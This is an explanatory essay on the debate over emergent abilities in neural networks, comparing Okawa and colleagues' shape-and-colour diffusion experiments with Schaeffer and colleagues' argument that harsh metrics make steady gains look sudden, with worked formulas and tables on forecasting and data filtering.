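# Okawa et al., "Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively", and the debate over emergent abilities

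## Emergent abilities and the argument that the metric creates them

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained small image generators on pictures of coloured shapes and found that the generators suddenly became able to draw combinations missing from the training pictures. They attributed this suddenness to multiplication: a drawing is right only if its shape, colour and size are all right, so weakness in one skill limits accuracy on the whole drawing. Also at NeurIPS 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used nearly the same multiplication to argue that many sudden gains in language models come from the way researchers score the models.

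The image generators were conditional diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture is left, and a conditional one is guided by a description of the wanted image. Compositional generalization means producing a correct output for a combination of familiar features when that combination was absent from the training data. For example, a model trained on red circles, red triangles and blue circles might correctly draw a blue triangle.

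### The 2022 definition and why it worried people

The dispute began with language models, neural networks that learn to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Developers measure their size in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a graph of performance against scale, the curve stays near random guessing up to some threshold and then rises well above it.

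"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists dozens of cases. On one set of arithmetic problems, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, with the jump at 68 billion. The most instructive case is probably Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general type, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the redesign that the GPT-3 team had proposed.

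From this literature, Schaeffer and colleagues identified two features of emergent abilities. The abilities are sharp, meaning they seem to go instantly from absent to present, and unpredictable, meaning nobody can tell beforehand at what model size this will happen.

Unpredictability is the feature of emergent abilities that matters most for safety. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) had pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that developers can predict how a model's average error on broad text will fall with scale, yet particular skills can appear without warning. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion model 8% and the 175-billion model 80%. Ganguli and colleagues warned that harmful abilities might appear in the same way, absent from every smaller model that anyone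 could have tested.

A developer who wants to know whether the next model will help an amateur break into a computer network has only present models to judge from. Their scores give no warning if that ability is emergent in the 2022 sense, but if the metric creates the jump, a finer score on the same models would give one. Schaeffer took the second view in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), saying of artificial general intelligence that "we should be able to see it coming". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, still list sudden gains as a problem for planners and report that researchers disagree about how unpredictable they are. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also presents the suddenness as contested.

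### How steady progress can look like a jump

A metric is the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score. Schaeffer and colleagues noticed that emergent abilities seemed to appear mostly under harsh metrics, and they proposed a simple model of why that would happen.

It starts from the loss. When a model predicts a token, it spreads probability over all the tokens that could come next. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. A model that gave the right token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69, and a model that was certain and correct has a loss of zero. Across many families of networks, researchers have found that average loss falls as a power law when the number of parameters N grows. So suppose that, for the task in hand,

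loss(N) = (N/c)^a

where c is a positive constant and a is a negative one, which makes the loss shrink as N rises. Undoing the logarithm gives the chance of getting a single token right:

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^a)

This rises smoothly towards 1. Now take a task whose answer is L tokens long, such as a sum with L digits, and give the model a point only if every token is correct. This is an all-or-nothing score, and benchmarks usually call it exact match or simply accuracy. If mistakes on different tokens are independent of each other, the chance of earning the point is the single-token chance multiplied by itself L times:

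accuracy(N) ≈ p(N)^L = [exp(−(N/c)^a)]^L

A researcher could instead use token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. It gives partial credit, since each correct token lowers the distance even if other tokens are wrong. Its expected value is roughly L × (1 − p(N)).

With answers five tokens long, the two ways of scoring come apart like this:

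| Chance of getting one token right | Chance of getting all five right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0003 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

Moving from 0.2 to 0.5 removes one and a half mistakes from the average answer, and so does moving from 0.5 to 0.8. The first gain raises exact match by three percentage points and the second by thirty. Someone who saw only the middle column would conclude that the model barely improved until it suddenly learned to add.

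Small tests make the illusion worse. A model at 0.2 gets about one answer in 3,000 completely right, so on a test of a few hundred questions it will most likely score exactly zero, and a researcher will record the ability as absent when correct answers are only rare. Large gaps between model sizes also make the illusion worse, because almost any rising curve seems to jump suddenly if its last two points are far enough apart. In March 2023 OpenAI offered the public four models of this family, and the largest, with 175 billion parameters, was 26 times the size of the next largest.

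Multiple-choice tests distort in a different way, which doesn't involve multiplication. A model usually gets a point if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any other. Suppose that on a two-option question, the probability of the correct option rises from 0.40 to 0.48 to 0.52 as models grow. The score stays at 0 for the first two models and jumps to 1 for the third. The Brier score, which here is the squared gap between 1 and that probability, improves steadily from 0.36 to 0.27 to 0.23.

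Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their model is rough. Mistakes on neighbouring tokens are not really independent, and the power law is only an illustration. But their argument does require loss to fall smoothly *on the task in question*. The well-established power laws describe loss on a broad mass of text, and Ganguli and colleagues had already explained why they may not hold for a single task. Any one task is a tiny part of what a language model does, so loss on it can change quickly while the average hardly changes. Whether this happens on a given task has to be tested by experiment.

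### The three tests

The most direct test used arithmetic, where GPT-3 was famous for sudden jumps in performance. Schaeffer and colleagues had the GPT-3 family multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. When they rescored the same answers by token edit distance, performance improved gradually with size. They then generated enough additional test questions to measure very low scores, and found that even the smallest models did better than chance on exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

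This is good evidence because both graphs show the same models, but it covers only two tasks and four model sizes. A smooth curve through four points may not help much with prediction, and the paper does not try to predict the largest model's score from the scores of the three smaller ones.

For other model families, they had to rely on published results, so they used those from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. They reasoned that if an ability really appears suddenly in a model, it should do so under any reasonable metric. To search for jumps, they used an existing "emergence score", which divides the gap between a family's best and worst results by the typical step from one model size to the next. The score is high when one big step accounts for most of the rise. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed any sign of emergence. In a list of emergent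 abilities that Jason Wei had annotated by hand, only 4 of the 39 did, and exact match and the multiple-choice rule described above accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

That 92% would mean less if nearly every task used only those two metrics, but Schaeffer and colleagues say that BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, so the jumps could have appeared under other metrics and mostly didn't. When they used the Brier score to rescore the multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had seemed to jump, the jumps disappeared. They also suspect that chance produced some of the claims of emergence. About 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families give some 88,000 combinations (the paper says about a million), and a few of these will look like sudden gains by chance.

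In their remaining test, they switched from a gentle metric to a harsh one instead. As far as they knew, nobody had reported abrupt new abilities in image models, so they tried to produce some by changing the metric. They trained autoencoders, networks that squeeze an image through a narrow layer and then rebuild it, on a standard set of small photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted the share of images whose error fell below a fixed cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly at certain cutoffs.

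They produced the same effect with transformers, the type of network behind most language models, which they trained to classify handwritten characters from a dataset called Omniglot. Accuracy rose gradually with model size when they scored each image separately, but sharply when they counted a sequence as correct only if the model classified every image in it correctly. Sequences of three images were enough to produce the sharp rise. A similar scoring rule had the same effect for a network that classifies handwritten digits.

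In a 2024 AIhub interview, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?*, Brando Miranda likened this part of the work to an interventional experiment, in which one changes a single variable and observes the effect. The comparison is fair. The vision tests establish that a harsh metric is *enough* to make gradual progress look like a jump. They can't show that any given jump in a language model came about that way, so the evidence for that has to come from the arithmetic results and the LaMDA rescoring.

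### What the argument leaves standing

Schaeffer and colleagues make a more careful claim than the word "mirage" in their title suggests. They write that language models may well have emergent abilities, and that their argument concerns some of the abilities others had already claimed. They could not query several of the models behind those claims, including PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher. They discuss a rival explanation, in which the power law itself has a break and the jump is real, and conclude that "both explanations could be true". They also concede that the best metric may depend on what people want from a model, and that they know of no study on whether human judgement has its own threshold.

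Wei and colleagues had already made part of this case in 2022, when they warned that scoring long answers by exact match can make an accumulation of small improvements look like emergence. They also measured the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it fell at model sizes where the usual scores were still flat. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because performance on three tasks that required written answers still jumped under metrics that give partial credit. Two of those metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, measure the overlap of words between an answer and a reference text. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that in simulations both drop steeply when the error per token rises only a little. BLEU in its usual form gives zero to an answer that shares no run of four tokens with the reference, however good the rest of it is. Metrics that give partial credit may therefore still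 penalize small errors heavily. Scores on the third metric, BLEURT, which uses a trained network to grade the text, also jumped, and Schaeffer and colleagues don't analyze it in this way.

Jason Wei's blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, written after the mirage paper appeared, makes a different objection, that users often want exactly the right answer. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but he argues that giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and wouldn't show whether the model can add. Miranda replies in the AIhub interview that schools do give partial credit. A pupil who forgets to carry a one still gets some marks, because one slip doesn't show that the pupil can't do arithmetic.

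Both views are partly right, and the choice of score depends on its purpose. A researcher forecasting the next model, like a teacher assessing a pupil, wants to measure partial progress. For the consequences of a model already in use, Wei's view seems better, as dangerous abilities illustrate. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a step up in cyber ability over earlier frontier models. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity*, the model turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack a system), while its predecessor had produced two. That count is an all-or-nothing score because it includes only exploits that work. Perhaps a partial-credit score would have shown the predecessor getting most of the steps right, but the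 people who defend Firefox would still have had 181 exploits to deal with.

Wei agreed that a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if researchers could use it to predict the jump in the score they care about, but had seen no substantial evidence that they could. The loss curves from 2022 had not made such predictions possible. On one of the six tasks, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, the loss had a large kink, so it lacked the smoothness that the mirage argument assumes.

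Neither side had an experiment that measured improvement on a whole task alongside improvement on its parts. Wei and colleagues had suggested building a synthetic task from several sub-tasks, then recording how each sub-task improves and what happens when they combine. Okawa and colleagues built something close to this using circles and triangles.

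## The Okawa experiment: learning to combine shape, size and colour

Okawa and colleagues kept their images simple so that they could list every combination of features and control which ones the generator was trained on. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels and shows one object on a blank background. The object is a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. Three features with two values each give eight combinations, and each combination defines a concept class, such as small blue triangles. Images within a class differ in other ways, such as the object's position.

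The team rendered 5,000 images with the 3D program Blender and labelled each with three binary digits, one per feature, instead of a written description. A generator that works from text can fail because its text component encodes the description badly. The digits remove that possibility, so if the generator can't draw a small blue triangle, the problem is in how it learned to draw.

### Four classes for training, four for testing

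The concept distance between two classes is the number of features in which they differ. Large red circles are at distance 1 from large blue circles and at distance 3 from small blue triangles. Drawing each class as a point and joining the classes at distance 1 gives a cube with the eight classes at its corners. Okawa and colleagues call such a drawing a concept graph.

Okawa et al. trained the generator on one corner of the cube, large red circles, and on the three neighbouring corners, which each differ from the first in one feature. This is the smallest training set in which each feature changes on its own.

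| Concept class | In the training set? | Distance from the nearest training class |
|---|---|---|
| Large red circle | Yes | 0 |
| Large red triangle | Yes | 0 |
| Large blue circle | Yes | 0 |
| Small red circle | Yes | 0 |
| Large blue triangle | No | 1 |
| Small blue circle | No | 1 |
| Small red triangle | No | 1 |
| Small blue triangle | No | 2 |

A generator could fit the training images by memorizing four classes of picture, or by learning three separate skills (changing the shape, colour and size) and combining them. Only a generator with the separate skills should be able to draw the other four classes.

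The paper's list of training classes includes a small *blue* circle, which is almost certainly a slip for a red one. If the circle were blue, red would no longer be the majority colour, which the authors say it was, and small blue triangles would be at distance 1 from the training set instead of 2.

### How they scored the drawings

After every epoch, or pass through the training set, the generator produced 50 images for each class, too many for people to check by eye. So Okawa and colleagues trained three probes, small classifiers that each identified one feature of an image. The probes were 100% accurate on test images from the original dataset.

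The paper defines the score in two ways. In the main text, it is the product of the probabilities that the three probes assign to the requested shape, colour and size. In the appendix, an image scores 1 if all three probes predict the requested value and 0 otherwise, and these scores are averaged over the 50 images. The two definitions agree when the probes are confident, with probabilities close to 0 or 1, but differ on ambiguous drawings. Suppose the requested colour is blue and the drawing is purple, with the shape and size clearly right. If the colour probe assigns blue a probability of 0.6, the drawing scores 0.6 under the first definition and 1 under the second. At a probability of 0.4, the scores are 0.4 and 0.

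Random guessing gets each feature right half the time, so it gets all three right one time in eight. With only 50 drawings per class, chance can easily shift a mid-range score by five or ten percentage points, so small fluctuations in the curves mean little.

### The order in which the skills appeared

By about epoch 4, the generator could draw crude shapes of roughly the right size. Colour took much longer. Until about epoch 10, the drawings were heavily biased towards red, whatever colour the researchers asked for. Around epoch 20, the generator learned to use blue for the unseen classes at distance 1. Around epoch 40, it suddenly learned to use blue for small triangles, which are at distance 2.

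Okawa and colleagues link the red bias to the training images, most of which were red, but that can't be the whole explanation. If the four training classes were equally common, red objects, large objects and circles each made up three quarters of the images, yet the generator learned size and shape early. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, later found that generators learn a feature sooner when changing it alters the pixels more.

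Accuracy also rose in order of distance in two variations of the experiment. When the team added a fourth feature, a white or black background, accuracy rose first at distance 1, then 2, then 3. The pattern was similar when they removed the network's global attention, a mechanism that lets it relate distant parts of an image to each other.

A survey, *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025), cites the experiment as evidence that the number of training steps grows exponentially with concept distance. The reported epochs, 20 and 40, don't establish this, because a straight line fits two points as well as an exponential does. Okawa et al.'s own mathematical model, described below, predicts much slower growth.

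For small blue triangles, Okawa and colleagues plotted an all-or-nothing score (their multiplicative measure) and a partial-credit score (their additive measure) on the same graph. The all-or-nothing score stayed low for most of training and then rose sharply, while the partial-credit score rose more evenly.

For example, suppose that shape and size are each right in 95% of drawings, but colour in only 10%. The average of the three is 67%, which suggests the model has made good progress, but their product is 9%. If colour then improves to 95%, the average rises by 28 points and the product by 77.

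Okawa and colleagues describe the partial-credit curve as "deceptively suggesting smooth progress", whereas Schaeffer and colleagues would say that the all-or-nothing curve is the deceptive one.

A companion graph has a separate curve for each feature. The generator became good at changing the colour of small triangles only in the final stage of training, which held back the score for the whole drawing. Colour also limited the score for the other two unseen blue classes, while shape limited it for small red triangles, the only unseen class in red.

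### The hypothesis and its toy model

The team hypothesizes from these curves that some of the sudden improvement in large neural networks in general, as size and computing power increase, happens because many tasks are combinations of simpler ones. A model needs all the component skills at once, as in a logical AND. In NTT Research's *AI Learning Curves and Neural Network Training*, co-author Hidenori Tanaka compares this to learning quantum mechanics, which requires some linear algebra, classical mechanics, and electricity and magnetism. A student who never learned linear algebra won't get far, even with a strong grasp of the other subjects.

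To see how such a requirement plays out over time, Okawa and colleagues built a toy model. Suppose that a task needs n component skills, or "atomic abilities" in the paper's terms. At each training step, the model has a probability p of acquiring any particular skill that it still lacks. The chance that it still lacks that skill after t steps is (1 − p)^t, so the chance that it has acquired it is 1 − (1 − p)^t. The task needs all n skills, and if the model acquires them independently of each other, the chances multiply:

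P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

Besides independence, the formula assumes that the model never forgets a skill. To find when P reaches some threshold q, one solves for t and rounds up to a whole step:

t = log(1 − q^(1/n)) / log(1 − p)

If p = 0.05 and the threshold is 50%, a task that needs one skill reaches the threshold at step 14. At that step, the chance of having all the skills for a ten-skill task is only about 0.1%. The ten-skill task reaches 50% at step 53, and a hundred-skill task at step 97. The delay grows with the logarithm of the number of skills, by about 40 steps for each tenfold increase.

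The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the delay. Ten features with two values each give 1,024 concept classes, and twenty give more than a million. A model with all the component skills could in principle produce every combination, so Okawa and colleagues expect an "explosion of capabilities" if training goes on long enough.

The toy model fits the experiment only loosely. It makes every skill equally hard, but colour was much harder for the generator than shape or size. The gap between epochs 20 and 40 is a bigger problem. By epoch 20, the generator could draw large triangles and small circles in blue. If making an object blue were a single skill, learned once and kept, the generator should have been able to draw small blue triangles almost immediately, since colour was the only thing it still got wrong in them. It needed about 20 more epochs. What it learned about colour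 in one setting seems to have carried over to the next only gradually, and the formula does not represent this.

### Rare examples and the filtering of harmful data

The researchers also varied how many examples of a feature the generator saw. They changed the number of large blue circles in the training set from 0 to 300, and in a separate experiment did the same with large red triangles. About 10 blue circles were enough for the generator to start learning to change colour. It showed no sign of learning to change shape until it had seen a higher, critical number of triangles. In both experiments, the generator needed more examples for the unseen classes than for the training classes.

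Okawa et al. suggest that their results matter for safety. Developers often try to keep a generator from producing harmful images by removing such images from its training data, but they will almost certainly miss a few in a large dataset. If a model learns a skill only above some critical number of examples, the few that remain may do no harm, and the filtering need not be perfect.

The result for colour is a problem for this suggestion, because if 10 images can teach a skill, a filter fails when it misses only 10. A developer would also have to know the threshold for each harmful skill in advance, and the two features in this experiment had quite different thresholds even though both were trivial.

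More recent work on language models suggests that imperfect filtering can be effective. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep models from learning medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and used a classifier to find medical content in the training text. When they filtered individual tokens, their largest model did no better on medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the factor was only about 30. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because larger models might have learned more from the medical text that the classifier missed.

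The classifier's mistakes weakened the filtering. But Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier could work well, given enough training compute, if they set it to remove more text and accepted losing some harmless material. The advice from the shapes experiment was nearly the opposite, since Okawa and colleagues hoped that developers could stop filtering once few enough examples remained.

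### When the training set is badly chosen

The main experiment used a training set in which each feature changed while the others stayed the same. Okawa and colleagues also tried a set of large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small blue triangles. This set still included both sizes, shapes and colours, but its only small objects were triangles. When the researchers asked for small circles, in red or in blue, the generator drew small triangles. It had apparently learned to treat "small" and "small triangle" as the same thing.

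They then tried to repair the generator by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on additional data. Adding large blue triangles did not help, perhaps because they carry no information about small circles, and the generator kept drawing triangles in their place. Adding small circles, either red or blue, also failed, because the generator lost abilities it had already learned, including getting the shape and colour of large blue triangles right. This loss contradicts the toy model's assumption that a network never forgets a skill.

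In an appendix, the team describes repeating the experiments with mirrored training sets, made by swapping the values of a feature so that the training classes sat at different corners of the cube. They mirrored the good and bad sets in two ways each. One of the mirrored good sets failed, again with triangles instead of circles, and one of the mirrored bad sets worked perfectly. Mirroring leaves the concept distances unchanged, so distance alone can't predict whether a generator will learn to combine features. Okawa and colleagues report a bias towards drawing small objects as triangles. Perhaps a small circle and a small triangle are hard to tell apart at 28 by 28 pixels.

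### From shapes to faces and crowded scenes

The team trained a generator on 15,000 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, to see whether their findings extended to real images. The three features were gender, smiling and hair colour. The results only partly matched the earlier findings. Accuracy generally rose first for the classes at distance 1 and later for the class at distance 2, but one unseen class at distance 1 improved before the training classes did. The team attributes this to the imbalance between women and men in the photographs.

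Not every class reached full accuracy, which Okawa et al. attribute to limited training time. The scoring must also have contributed, because the classifiers that judged the faces were only 96% accurate on gender, 86% on smiling and 95% on hair colour. If their errors are independent, even a perfect generator would score only about 78% (0.96 × 0.86 × 0.95).

The generator learned to draw women sooner than men, who were less common in the data, and the delay for men grew with concept distance. Okawa and colleagues therefore advise developers not to stop training as soon as a model fits its training data, because it learns to draw underrepresented groups later. Tanaka told NTT Research that drawing such unseen combinations takes 10 to 100 times more training. The reported results for the shapes are only at the bottom of that range, with a tenfold increase from about 4 epochs for the first rough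 drawings to about 40 for the last class.

Both datasets have one main subject per image. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested scenes with several objects. In one task, the generator had to draw a sphere and a cube, each in one of ten colours, which gives 100 combinations. In others, it had to combine a colour with a number of objects, or with the position of one object relative to another. The researchers left between 10% and 80% of the combinations out of training, but the generator still saw every colour, number and position.

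Accuracy on the unseen combinations fell as more combinations were left out of training. More training data helped but did not solve the problem. Colour pairs held up best and spatial relations worst. Jeong and colleagues argue that the earlier successes depended on single objects with continuously varying features, which gave the generator dense coverage of the possible combinations. They also found that uneven data mattered less than how crowded the scene was. When they trained a generator on 10,000 images to draw the right number of objects, its accuracy peaked early and then declined while the training loss kept falling, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model never forgets.

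Okawa and colleagues caution against treating their observations as definitive conclusions about large modern models. They compare their generator to the mice and fruit flies that neuroscientists study to form hypotheses about the human brain, and note that doctors can't apply findings from mice directly to patients.

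## Where the two papers agree and where they part

Okawa and colleagues argue that ability grows nonlinearly because a task requires every skill at once. They cite the mirage paper in support, as "concurrent work making similar claims". The mathematics is similar because both papers multiply success rates, so the product stays low until every factor is high.

Schaeffer and colleagues also discuss an idea close to the Okawa hypothesis. Eric Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 that language modelling consists of many separate sub-tasks, or "quanta", that networks learn. A larger network learns more of them, so it is more likely to have all the ones a given task requires. Schaeffer and colleagues call the idea very interesting and say it merits more study.

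But Okawa and colleagues use the multiplication to describe how an ability grows, while Schaeffer and colleagues use it to describe how a harsh score can make steady growth look sudden. Okawa and colleagues had called the two claims similar, but a year later three of the four co-wrote *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024), which presents compositionality and the choice of metric as contrasting explanations of sudden gains.

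### Which score measures the ability?

Schaeffer and colleagues produced jumps in image classifiers' scores by grading them on arbitrary bundles of handwritten characters and digits. The images in a bundle were unrelated, and nobody needs a classifier to get ten unrelated digits all correct.

In the shapes experiment, the request determines which features are bundled together. If someone asks for a small blue triangle and gets a small red one, the result is wrong even though two of the three features are right. Arithmetic is more like the triangle than like the bundles of digits, because all the digits of a sum belong to one answer. The blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* makes the same point about long chains of reasoning, where one wrong step can make everything after it wrong.

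So for many tasks the all-or-nothing score is the natural one, but it doesn't show how the model changed. The same post compares a model to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. The hurdle is a good test, but a coach who measured only clearances would miss most of the progress.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines emergence relative to a series of models, a set of questions and a metric. On this view, "did the model suddenly learn to add?" has no answer until someone specifies all three.

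Partial credit raises a problem of its own, which is what to give credit for. Lubana and colleagues object that token edit distance ignores how numbers work. The answer to 10 + 11 is 21. A model that answers 22 is off by one, and a model that answers 11 is off by ten, but each has one wrong digit and so they score the same. (The formula in their paper averages the gaps between digits and gives both answers 0.5, although the text says 1. Under the definition that Schaeffer and colleagues use, each answer needs one substitution. The two answers tie either way.)

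This shows that the metric is crude, but not that a better one would bring the jump back, because the obvious replacement, numerical error, also gives partial credit, with an error of 1 for 22 and 10 for 11. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) explains the mirage argument through numerical closeness, saying that 376 seems a much more accurate answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34. Under token edit distance, however, 978 scores as well as 376, since each differs from 378 by one digit.

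Numerical error can mislead too. A pupil who adds 47 and 38 but forgets to carry the one writes 75 instead of 85, while a pupil who guesses might write 84. The guess has the smaller numerical error, and the two answers tie on token edit distance, but a teacher who saw the working would probably prefer 75. A score that tracks progress in learning addition has to follow the steps of addition. I think this is the lasting part of the objection from Lubana and colleagues, who want metrics to reflect the structure of the task. The probes in the shapes experiment come close to this, with one for each skill, but only because the researchers had built the task from three known features.

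### Is the jump in the model or in the score?

If a generator already gets shape and size right every time, the product of the three success rates equals its success rate for colour. If colour accuracy rises from 0.1 to 0.9, so does the product, while the average of the three rates rises only from 0.70 to 0.97.

Neither paper does this calculation, and the result is awkward for both. In this case, multiplication explains why the score stays near zero for so long despite good shapes and sizes, but the score's final rise is exactly as sudden as the colour curve's. The averaged score looks smooth only because averaging divides that steep rise by three.

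Multiplication steepens the curve when the skills improve together. If three skills have equal success rates, raising each rate from 0.46 to 0.97 raises their product from 0.1 to 0.9. The formula from Schaeffer and colleagues describes this case, since it gives every token the same chance of being right. The small blue triangles were closer to the bottleneck case, where one skill holds back the whole, because the model learned colour last. Much of the suddenness in Okawa and colleagues' main example must therefore come from the colour skill itself, and their hypothesis doesn't explain why the model learned colour when it did.

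A defender of the mirage argument can reasonably reply that the colour curve is also a score. The probe has to choose between red and blue, so if the drawings drifted from red through purple to blue over ten epochs, measured accuracy would jump when they crossed the probe's boundary. The autoencoders seemed to improve suddenly for a similar reason, when their errors crossed a cutoff. Plotting the average amount of blue in the drawings at each epoch would show whether this happened. Okawa and colleagues print averaged images next to the probes' classifications, but they judge progress by the classifications.

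The warning from Schaeffer and colleagues about small tests also applies here. With 50 drawings per class, the lowest all-or-nothing score above zero is 2%. A generator that drew small blue triangles correctly 1% of the time would score zero in about three epochs out of five. Accuracy could therefore have grown slowly from, say, 0.1% to 1% while the curve looked flat. Growth from 10% to 50% would still be visible, so the small test size doesn't explain the steep part of the curve.

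Better scoring may not remove every jump. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic told Quanta Magazine that jumps remain in the literature even for one-step predictions and continuous metrics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some, but not all, reported cases of emergence.

### How sharp is a product?

Both sides say that longer or more complex tasks produce sharper jumps. Okawa and colleagues write that learning in their toy model becomes "much sharper" as the number of skills grows. In the AIhub interview, Miranda says that sharp jumps should appear even when the answer is a single token, and that longer answers should make this "even worse".

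Their own formulas don't quite support this. The table shows when the chance of having every skill reaches 10% and 90% in the toy model, given a 5% chance of learning each missing skill at each step. Neither paper reports these figures, but they follow from the formula.

| Skills needed | Step at which the chance reaches 10% | Step at which it reaches 90% | Steps between | Later step divided by earlier |
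|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 45 | 43 | 22 |
| 10 | 31 | 89 | 58 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 74 | 134 | 60 | 1.8 |

The climb takes slightly more training steps as skills are added, levelling off at about 60. It gets sharper only relative to the time already elapsed. A hundred-skill ability shows no sign of emerging for 74 steps, so the climb over the next 60 may well seem sudden, but a single skill makes the same climb in only 43 steps.

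The toy model also assumes some suddenness. It treats each skill as a random variable with two values, absent or fully learned, so in any one training run the combined ability appears in a single step, when the last missing skill is learned. The smooth curves show the probability, across many runs, that this has happened. An ability that requires only one skill appears just as abruptly within a single run.

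Something similar happens in the formula for language models. Accuracy on an answer of L tokens is exp(−L × (N/c)^a), where N is the number of parameters and a is negative. One can absorb the L into the constant c:

L × (N/c)^a = (N/c′)^a, where c′ = c × L^(1/|a|)

The curve for a long answer is therefore the single-token curve moved to models that are L^(1/|a|) times larger. On a logarithmic axis, which researchers usually use for model size, the curve shifts to the right without changing shape. If a = −1, a five-token answer needs a model five times larger than a one-token answer does, and if a = −0.5, it needs one 25 times larger.

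The curve for a longer answer can still look sharper in a graph, because the graph covers a limited range of model sizes. The smallest model shown may already be halfway up the curve for a one-token answer but still on the flat part of the curve for a five-token answer.

The formula also limits how much of a jump a harsh score can create. Raising accuracy from 10% to 90% requires the loss per token to fall about 22-fold, however long the answer is. If the loss falls that much within a tenfold increase in model size, the model really is improving quickly at the task.

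The GPT-3 figures in the first section allow a rough check. Accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion. By this formula, the loss on the answers fell about 11-fold while the model grew about 13-fold. Loss on general text falls far more slowly as models grow, so the scoring did not just make slow progress look like a jump. But an 11-fold fall over a 13-fold increase in size is close to a power law with an exponent of −0.9, which is smooth and might have been predictable.

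### Can anyone predict the gain?

If loss on a task follows a power law, even tiny scores are useful for forecasting. Suppose that models with 1 and 2 billion parameters get 0.1% and 2.5% of answers right. The natural logarithms of these scores are −6.9 and −3.7, so doubling the size divided the logarithm by about 1.9. If each further doubling does the same, accuracy will be about 14% at 4 billion parameters, 35% at 8 billion and 57% at 16 billion. On a test of 100 questions, the smaller model would probably have scored zero, which would have made the forecast impossible. A test of 10,000 questions would make it feasible.

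This is the practical side of the mirage argument, and Schaeffer has since emphasized it more than the word "mirage". In a 2024 podcast interview, Imbue's *Rylan Schaeffer, Stanford*, he says "the jury is definitely still out" on whether emergent abilities exist. For him, the main lesson is that forecasters have to consider together how the model improves, which metric is used to score it and how much test data there is.

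Such a forecast works only if the trend continues, and nobody knows beforehand for which tasks it will. Wei notes that developers predicted GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, while other behaviours are unpredictable even from a model trained with half as much. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly told Quanta Magazine that the mirage paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when, so in that sense the abilities are still unpredictable.

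The multiplicative account has the same gap. If researchers know how each component skill improves, they can multiply the curves to predict when the whole task will become possible. But suppose a generator always gets shape and size right and never gets colour right. Its all-or-nothing score stays at 0 and its partial-credit score stays at 67%. Partial credit shows that something is missing, and separate probes show that it is colour, but none of these measures shows when the generator will learn to get colour right.

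The date may not be fixed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) cites earlier work showing that abilities emerge randomly across initializations, the random settings from which a network starts training. If so, anyone forecasting such a skill could at most give a range of dates with probabilities.

Outside toy experiments, researchers often don't have a list of components. *Emergent abilities and grokking* argues that we may not know how to break a complex task into simpler predictable parts, especially before we have solved it. Someone could then predict a large model's loss precisely and still not know which new tasks it will be able to do. This seems to me the strongest reason to think new abilities would remain unpredictable even if every individual skill improved smoothly.

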